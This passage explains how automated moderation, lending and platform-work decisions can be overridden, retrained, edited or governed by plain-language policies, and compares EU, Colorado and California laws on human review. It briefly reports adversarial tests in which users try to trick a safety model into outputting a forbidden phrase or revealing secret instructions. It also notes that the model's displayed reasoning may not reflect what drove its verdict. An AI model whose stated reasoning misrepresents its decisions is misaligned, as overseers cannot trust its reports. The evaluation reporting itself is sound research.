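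Some of the 400 changes may not come from the new labels, since retraining on identical data can also change individual decisions. The forum could check by training another model on the old labels. If that model differs from the original on 300 posts, retraining alone probably accounts for most of the changes.

Training can also damage an ability that nobody meant to change. OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard models it announced in 2025 by further training two of its general language models to apply written policies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a developer forbids the model to output a certain phrase and a user tries to trick it into doing so. The larger model's score fell from 0.91 before the extra training to 0.79 after it, and the smaller one's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The larger model improved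 from 0.83 to 0.99 on a test of keeping its instructions secret. The tests covered chat, a use for which OpenAI does not recommend these models, and OpenAI has no explanation for the drop.

### Changing precedents without retraining

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, that avoids retraining by keeping the labels outside the model. The system stores 40,000 labeled past posts as precedents. It turns a new post into a structured summary and finds the 16 most similar precedents. The new post gets the most common label among those that resemble it closely enough. If none do, the post goes to a person.

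With this system, the gaming forum could relabel the warnings in its library, and similar posts would get the new decision at once. Staff could also look up which precedents led to a decision, so a member who complained could dispute them.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which get a different label when the policy changes. Across several risk levels, they report precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging) of up to 86.8% and recall (the share of offending posts the system caught) of up to 90.1%. The system's own developers built the test. Relabelling also takes a lot of work, because somebody would have to revise about 8,000 precedents if the library changed at the same rate as the test posts.

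### Overrides as training data

Many of the labels used to retrain a model come from its operators. When a moderator restores a post that the model removed, the log records the post and both decisions, and engineers can use the moderator's decision as the correct answer when they next retrain the model. An override in one case thus contributes to an amendment, often without anyone proposing or reviewing it.

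The operator's mistakes enter the model in the same way. The hypothetical worker who overrode 100 of 1,000 predictions was right in only 30 of those cases. If engineers treat all 1,000 final decisions as correct, they get 190 wrong labels, 70 from bad overrides and 120 from the old model's mistakes that the worker did not override. The new model then learns those 120 mistakes as if a person had confirmed them.

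Shared habits persist in a large data set, where scattered mistakes partly cancel out. The weaker bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues tended to detain people who had no telephone number, although not having one predicted misconduct poorly. A model that learned from their decisions could learn this habit and apply it to every defendant, including those who would otherwise have come before a better judge.

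Even a correct override can make the next model less accurate if the training data don't include the reason for it. Suppose a loan officer overrides a model's rejection of Ruth because she has a permanent employment contract, which the model has no field for. After retraining, the model may be more likely to approve people whose records look like hers but who have no such contract. Engineers should add the missing fact as an input or leave the case out of the training data, and they need the officer's reason to identify such cases.

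A better source of labels is a random sample of cases that reviewers judge without seeing what the model or the operator decided. Real outcomes are better still, but the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Changing the model from the inside

Before 2025, researchers had already developed two ways of correcting a model more directly. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the first part estimates a few concepts that people can understand, and the second part calculates the result from those alone. The forum's version might estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a post names a cheat (*n*), tells readers how to get it (*g*) and warns against it (*w*). The second part might then be:

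score = 40*n* + 50*g* − 60*w*

Suppose a warning gets *n* = 1, *g* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1. Its score is 40 + 40 − 6 = 74, so the forum removes it. A moderator who sees these values can tell that *w* is wrong and set it to 1, which lowers the score to 20. This is an override because it corrects only this post, and the next warning may get the same wrong value. Engineers could amend the formula by raising 60 to 80, but this post would still score 72. The fault is in how the first part recognizes warnings, so they have to retrain that part to correct it.

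Such a model needs people to label its training posts for every concept. People can also correct only the concepts on the list. If it matters whether a post is a joke, but the list has no concept for that, a moderator can't make the correction. If engineers train both parts of the model together, the first part may also encode other information in the concept values, so that *w* no longer means exactly what its name suggests. Engineers can test for this by correcting the concept values on posts with known answers and checking whether the decisions improve.

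Specialists can also edit a network's numbers directly. In one layer of the network, a post produces a pattern of activity, *k*, which the layer multiplies by a grid of numbers, *W*, to get an output, *Wk*. If the editor wants the output *v* instead, the smallest change that achieves this is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Another post with the pattern *q* goes through the same grid, so its output changes too, by:

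(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*)

The fraction measures how far the two patterns overlap. For the post the editor wanted to fix, it is 1. If *k* is (1, 1, 0) and *q* is (1, 0, 1), it is one half, so the other post unintentionally gets half the correction. Only posts whose patterns have no overlap with *k* are unaffected. Practical editing methods are designed to limit changes to other inputs by taking typical patterns into account, but they can't account for every input the network will receive, and the side effects of repeated edits can add up. Testers therefore need to test the case they edited, rewordings of it, and many unrelated cases.

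### A policy that a language model reads

With a language model, staff can instead supply the policy in plain words along with each post. Palla and colleagues call this *policy-as-prompt*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way. They take a policy and a piece of content and produce a classification, with the reasoning that led to it. The forum could add the sentence "Allow posts that warn readers about a cheat, unless they explain how to get it", and the new policy would apply to the next post.

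A moderator could write that sentence without an engineer's help. OpenAI reports that it can update the policies in its internal version faster than it could retrain a classifier. But it acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. It therefore uses small classifiers to choose which content to check. If the forum did the same, posts that its small classifier let through would never be checked against the written policy, however it was worded.

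The main difficulty is that a language model learns how to apply a policy, so unlike a filter rule, it may not do exactly what the policy's text specifies.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a policy to apply. The policies averaged 16 to 33 rules, depending on the difficulty level. The model had to name exactly the rules the chatbot had broken, typically about six. At the easiest level, each rule applied independently. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest stated these kinds of rules using invented concepts defined in the policy.

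| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A model that found five of the six broken rules got no credit in this test, so the figures are worse than they would be if models only had to decide whether to keep or remove a post. Language models wrote the cases and supplied the official answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the answers, so a few of the errors counted against the tested models may be errors in the test. These results date from June 2026, and later models may do better.

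The mistakes are still relevant to the forum. Models, including GPT-5.5, sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed, which is much like mistaking a warning for an advertisement. They also often applied an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. The forum's new sentence contains an exception, so it could be misapplied in the same way. The last row of the table suggests that asking about one rule at a time, and supplying only the relevant parts of the policy, could reduce these mistakes.

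### Testing the change as well as the decisions

When a rule is deleted from a policy, the model should stop enforcing it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rules it had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. A forum's model could therefore keep enforcing a rule after the forum had repealed it.

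Reordering the rules also changed some verdicts, and DynaGuard's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were arguing for their own rival model, and all the models tested were small.

Rewording a policy can change a model's decisions even when the policy's meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify requests for music playlists under several versions of one policy. A version with different punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some requests. So someone who tidies up a policy's punctuation can change the rule by accident. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and recording every change to the text and the reason for it.

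Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence on the social network Bluesky. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation on 4,000 posts that the researchers had judged themselves. When the researchers added detailed enforcement rules to short definitions of what was forbidden, the models flagged roughly half as many ordinary posts and agreed better with people. About 95% of each model's decisions stayed the same, which is consistent with the improvement because most ordinary posts don't break any version of the policy.

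On a random sample of posts, the best model found 67% of the unsafe ones, compared with 12% for Bluesky's system. However, 45% of the posts it flagged had been judged safe by people, while Bluesky's system flagged no safe posts in that sample. When explaining their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, the two models examined most closely each did not cite about half of the policy's 177 rules. The uncited rules may not have applied to those posts, but someone who edited one would have little evidence that the edit had any effect.

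Llama Guard, a specialized safety model, agreed with people less closely than the general model it came from, even when given the full policy. A company that buys such a model may find that the policy it writes has little effect.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because they keep the policy fixed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of image filters for this and checks models on policies they were not trained on. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a measure that keeps the picture the same but changes the policy so that the correct decision reverses. The forum could run the same kind of test on its warnings. The decision should change from "remove" to "allow" when someone adds the new sentence, and change back when someone deletes it.

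### Editing the reasoning

Some systems let people intervene between the instruction and the result. *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a music-writing tool, all running on the language model GPT-4o. One hid the model's reasoning, so users could only reword their requests. Another displayed the reasoning but did not let users change it. The third, called Mutelier, let users delete and rewrite individual steps of the reasoning.

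The researchers recruited 180 musicians, a third of them beginners and a third with more than ten years' experience. Each used every version for two weeks, in varying order, with a week's break between them. One beginner wanted a piano phrase that was gentle but slightly unstable, and the tool kept producing plain broken chords. In Mutelier, she found and deleted a step that resolved the harmonic tension, and the next phrase kept the tension.

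A songwriter who wanted seven beats to the bar could see that the display-only version of the tool was converting his rhythm to an ordinary four, but he couldn't stop it.

Participants rated Mutelier highest and the version with hidden reasoning lowest for letting them question the tool, steer it and protect unusual ideas. Hu and colleagues plot these ratings but don't give the figures or test whether the differences could be due to chance. Some of the questions, such as whether users could challenge specific steps of the reasoning, nearly describe Mutelier's features. Mutelier also warned users when their music was becoming more conventional and offered alternatives, so editing may not fully explain its higher ratings.

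The researchers interviewed only six participants. One, a professional musician, wanted to keep the bare fifths and sliding notes of Cantonese opera. He deleted the step that filled them out into ordinary chords, but the next version did not fully reflect his change.

Editing a step in this way overrides the model for one piece of music, and the musician can hear whether it worked. A moderator who edits the reasoning about a post has a harder task, because the displayed steps may not have determined the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

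### What a plain-language policy restores

A policy written in plain words gives people back much of what the S4000 designers had. If the forum publishes it, members can read the rule about cheats, argue over its wording and propose changes without needing a programmer to translate them. They can also see from the text what the forum means to allow. None of the other substitutes in the table offers all of this for a rule as vague as "warns readers about a cheat".

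But the forum controls only part of what the model reads. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out that instructions from the model's developer take priority over those of its customers. Even a forum rule that looks firm is therefore one instruction in a hierarchy the forum did not set. They also expect some moderators to keep the text they give the model secret to make evasion harder, and communities to reword their rules to suit the model. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules themselves may lose the knowledge they need to improve them. The paper argues for these claims without testing them experimentally, but some moderators already keep their AutoModerator rules secret.

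Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions. That seems too strict for obvious advertisements, where a wrongly removed post does little harm if its author can appeal to a person. Their conclusion is more persuasive where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse.

The forum should test a new policy sentence on real posts before adopting it. The test should include warnings that the sentence should allow, advertisements that the model should still catch, and many other posts whose outcomes should not change. If the sentence wrongly changes one in 100 of those outcomes, a random sample of 100 such posts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes. With 300 posts, the chance falls to about 5%. When the supplier replaces the model, the staff have to test the same posts again, even if the policy hasn't changed.

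## Legal rights to an override, a review or a change

The gaming forum's staff can test and change their rule whenever they like, but a member whose post they wrongly removed can only ask them to. A courier suspended by a delivery app, or a loan applicant like Ruth, can also only ask. Unless a law gives these people a right to more, the organization that runs the system decides whether to consider their requests.

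### A remedy for one decision or for the system

A law can provide a remedy for a decision or for the system that produced it. Suppose a delivery platform uses software to detect couriers who fake their location. The software misreads the signal near a long tunnel, and in one month the platform suspends 200 honest couriers. Twenty ask for a review and get their accounts back. The other 180 remain suspended, and the software will flag more couriers next month. If the platform only repairs the software, next month's couriers are safe, but all 200 stay suspended until somebody reopens their cases. To help everyone, the platform has to repair the software and look for the couriers it has already harmed.

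Laws also differ in whether they give the power to an operator, the decision subject, or workers' representatives such as a trade union. Representatives can act for people who are afraid to complain or don't know they have grounds to.

The European Union has a law on personal data (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), one on artificial intelligence (the AI Act), and one on work that people get through apps (the Platform Work Directive). In the United States, Colorado has an act on automated decisions, and California has privacy regulations and a new employment law, SB 947.

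| Law | Who holds the power | Over one decision | Over the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision subject | Get a person to intervene, and contest the decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Operator | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Stop it, but not change its rule |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform's oversight staff | Override it | Evaluate its effects, after which the platform may have to change or drop it |
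| Platform Work Directive | Courier or other platform worker | Get reasons, a review and sometimes a correction | The platform must prevent similar decisions if this one infringed the worker's rights |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers' representatives | Request a review for a worker, where national law allows | Take part in evaluations and give views on substantial changes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decision subject | Correct the data and ask for human review | None |
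| California privacy regulations | Decision subject | Opt out, or appeal to a person | None |
| California SB 947 | Employer's reviewer | Confirm or reject the output before a dismissal | None |

### The right to a human under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

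If a bank's software rejected Ruth without anyone looking at her application, she could ask for a person to review it. She could also use Article 16 to have the other woman's missed payment removed from her record. The bank would normally have a month to respond. But Article 22 sets no standard for the review, so it doesn't settle how much evidence Ruth needs or when the bank must change its decision.

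The word "solely" limits the right a good deal. If a loan officer considers the model's score along with other information and then decides, the decision is not solely automated. European data protection authorities have said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture is not enough. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's credit, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the agency and the lender could each have attributed the decision to the other.

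Article 22 concerns the decision about Ruth. If she thinks the bank's model is unfair to everyone with an old missed payment, she can't demand changes herself, but she can complain to a data protection authority, which can order them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list the conditions under which organizations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, Ruth can argue that the bank didn't need to automate her rejection because its loan officers could have made the decision. The proposal would remove that argument but keep her right to human intervention afterwards.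 It can't change anyone's rights until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

### An override that the maker has to build in

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the power of a system's operators to override it. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many of those that organizations use to hire people, score their credit or decide on their benefits. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and be able to interrupt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

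The Act requires makers to let operators bypass and suspend the system, as in Schmidt and Simone's local control. This could restrict some designs that help people override well, such as the vending machine company's cap. A bank that put a similar cap on its loan officers would have trouble reconciling it with the Act's words "in any particular situation".

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This does not give operators the right to have the model changed, and Article 14 does not protect operators whose employers dislike their overrides. Decision subjects get less from the Act than operators do. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, but not to a reversal. Employers must also inform workers' representatives before they start using a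 high-risk system at work.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The digital omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A loan officer therefore can't yet rely on Article 14 at the end of 2026.

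### What a suspended courier can demand

The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers a much narrower field in far more detail. It applies to companies that organize paid work through an app or website, such as deliveries, taxi rides or cleaning. Most of its chapter on algorithmic management protects self-employed people as well as employees. The chapter covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on every suspension.

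Article 9 covers inspection. The platform must tell its couriers in plain language which kinds of decision its systems take or support, what data and main parameters they use, and how much weight those parameters have. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts. Couriers get a short version by their first working day, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version, which workers' representatives receive without asking. A courier who learned that location signals count heavily towards a fraud flag could at least suspect that the tunnel had caused the flag.

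Under Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. To oversee its systems, the platform must also employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Without that protection, a reviewer might approve the software's decisions to avoid trouble with their employer, for example if reinstating many couriers annoys a manager who wants fewer fraudulent deliveries.

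Under Article 11, the platform must also give a suspended courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. The courier, or in some countries a representative, can then request a review. The platform has two weeks from receiving the request to send a precise, reasoned reply.

If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadline for correction is oddly drafted, because it runs for two weeks from "the adoption of the decision". If the platform suspends a courier on 1 March and receives a request for review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to reply, but the directive, read literally, requires it to correct the decision by 15 March. National laws may have to clarify the deadline.

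The condition also makes the right to rectification narrower than contestability. A platform might wrongly rate a courier as slow and offer them worse routes without infringing any legal right. The courier would still be entitled to an explanation and a reasoned reply, but the directive doesn't clearly oblige the platform to change the rating. Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation, who could include some self-employed people who sell their services to consumers through a platform.

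The directive is most unusual in linking the two kinds of remedy. When a decision has infringed someone's rights, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system or ceasing to use it "if appropriate". One courier's successful complaint about the tunnel could therefore oblige the platform to fix the software for everybody. Article 10 also requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its systems' individual decisions affect people. If it finds infringements or a high risk of discrimination at work, it has the same duty to act. The evaluation could identify the 180 couriers who never complained, though the directive does not expressly require the platform to reopen every similar case.

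Article 13 requires a platform to inform and consult workers' representatives, before a change takes place, on decisions likely to introduce a monitoring or decision-making system or substantially change its use. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country and the cost is proportionate. This consultation corresponds to the review stage of an amendment. The representatives can object, but the directive gives them no veto.

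Article 14 gives couriers without representatives a right to information but not to consultation. The rights that Article 15 extends to representatives of the self-employed do not include consultation either. The people in the least secure position therefore have the least say over the system, although many of them can challenge its decisions.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential. EU member states must also protect couriers from retaliation. If dismissed couriers present facts suggesting that they were dismissed for using these rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

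### Four countries out of twenty-seven

A directive does not by itself bind a private company. Each member state has to *transpose* it (write it into national law), and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four member states had missed it. The Hungarian news site 444 named the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans.

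In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law to implement the Platform Work Directive, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The chamber that represents Germany's federal states had asked the government for a bill on 25 September (Eurofound, 2026). The Czech government had published a draft act, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

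The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers. Fines put pressure on governments, but in the meantime a suspended courier in Berlin has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law, while one in Milan should be able to use the new rights.

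Late laws may also be weaker than people hoped. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that Czech lawmakers will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections elsewhere in labour law. The directive forbids states to use it as grounds for lowering the general protection of platform workers.

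### Colorado's human review

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

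The new act drops the old duties of care and risk assessments for "high-risk" systems and relies mainly on notices to the people affected, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The old duties would have required companies to look for discrimination across all their decisions, whereas the new act mostly leaves people to notice problems in their own cases.

The act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with several exemptions. It applies when an automated output materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the decision, which is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not cover content moderation, so it would not help the forum member. On employment, it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to exclude a self-employed courier.

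If Ruth lived in Colorado, her bank would have to tell her that it used such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the system's role in plain language and explain her rights. She could then correct wrong personal data, such as the other woman's missed payment. Colorado's act does not require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she could not demand that the bank replace the estimate of 74% simply because she disagreed with it.

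She could also ask for *meaningful human review*, a term the act defines. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider relevant, available primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. Ruth's new employment contract seems to be the kind of evidence the reviewer should consider.

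The right to a review is weaker than the definition suggests, because the bank has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A bank might argue that carefully reviewing each small loan costs more than the loan earns. The state attorney general has to adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and the strength of the rights may depend heavily on those rules.

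Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so Ruth can't sue under it, though discrimination laws still apply. A company that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue. This grace period doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

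### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy. The regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. To "substantially" replace it means to use an output to decide without human involvement, according to a summary in the National Law Review. This sets much the same limit as the word "solely" in the GDPR. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

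Where the regulations apply, a business must let people opt out of significant automated decisions about them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes an exception for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with real authority to override the result. The business chooses which of the two to offer.

Someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all needs the opt-out, because an appeal comes only after the machine has decided. Ruth would probably do better with the appeal, because she doesn't object to the model's use, only to what it got wrong about her. Opting out would also send her whole application to a loan officer, who may judge credit less accurately than the model, as most of the bail judges did with misconduct. Neither option lets her change the model for other applicants.

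### A dismissal that a person has to confirm

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

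In most of the systems described so far, the output stands unless an operator overrides it. Under SB 947, however, an output on which the employer primarily relies has no effect until a person confirms it, so an employee should keep their job if the reviewer is too busy to look into the case.

The review's weak point is that the law lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data the system used. In Allegheny County, that would have meant checking a family's score against the false zeros that produced it, so the score would have seemed correct.

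Employees get a notice after the decision and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on the system and include a contact. Because the law does not define "primarily", an employer may be tempted to claim that the software was only one factor among many.

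Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a union federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, such as many couriers. According to HR Dive, he agreed with its author's concern but thought that version imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools.

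### Green's objection to human oversight

Almost all of these laws depend on a person who can correct the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (journal version 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that this is a mistake. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: some restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

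He concludes from the research on overrides that people are generally unable to do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human, who had little real control.

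In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the score's maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limitations and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence. Its approval therefore depended partly on judges being able to give the score the right weight without knowing how it worked.

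Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it through a democratic process, before the system harms anyone. Of the laws described here, the Platform Work Directive comes closest because it requires consultations and an evaluation every two years, but the platform carries out the evaluation itself and needs nobody's approval.

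One reply is that people in these systems do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several other roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A person may give reasons, take responsibility, slow down a process that runs too fast, or treat the person affected with dignity. A loan officer who listens to Ruth and explains the rejection has done something for her even if the result stays the same. But Crootof and her colleagues also warn lawmakers against adding a human without deciding what that person should do, and recognize that some people are there mainly to take the blame. Their reply therefore answers Green's first step better than his second.

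Another possible explanation is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which laws can change. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding of the system and the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Colorado's definition addresses power and understanding. The European directive also protects overseers from dismissal, which removes one reason to defer to the software. The example of the Allegheny hotline staff, who had independent records and the authority to act on them, suggests that such conditions matter. But laws can't easily supply good intentions, and a rule that reviewers must not "default to the system output" is hard to enforce because a reviewer may agree with the output whether or not they have thought carefully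 about it.

Green's evidence also applies less directly to appeals than to routine supervision. A worker who monitors thousands of predictions usually has the same information as the model and has to guess which predictions are wrong. A reviewer who hears an appeal gets a case that somebody has picked out, often with a document that was not in the model's input. The courier can explain the tunnel, and Ruth can show her contract. This gives the reviewer a better chance of improving on the model's prediction, but it only helps people who know about their right to a review and use it.

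Green's second concern remains even if individual appeals work well. A bank that reverses a few hundred rejections a year could cite its appeal process to defend a model that wrongly rejects thousands. Outsiders could judge that defence if they knew how many people had asked for a review, how many had won, and how many unchallenged rejections were wrong. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and grace periods under the new act, but the required report includes none of those figures.
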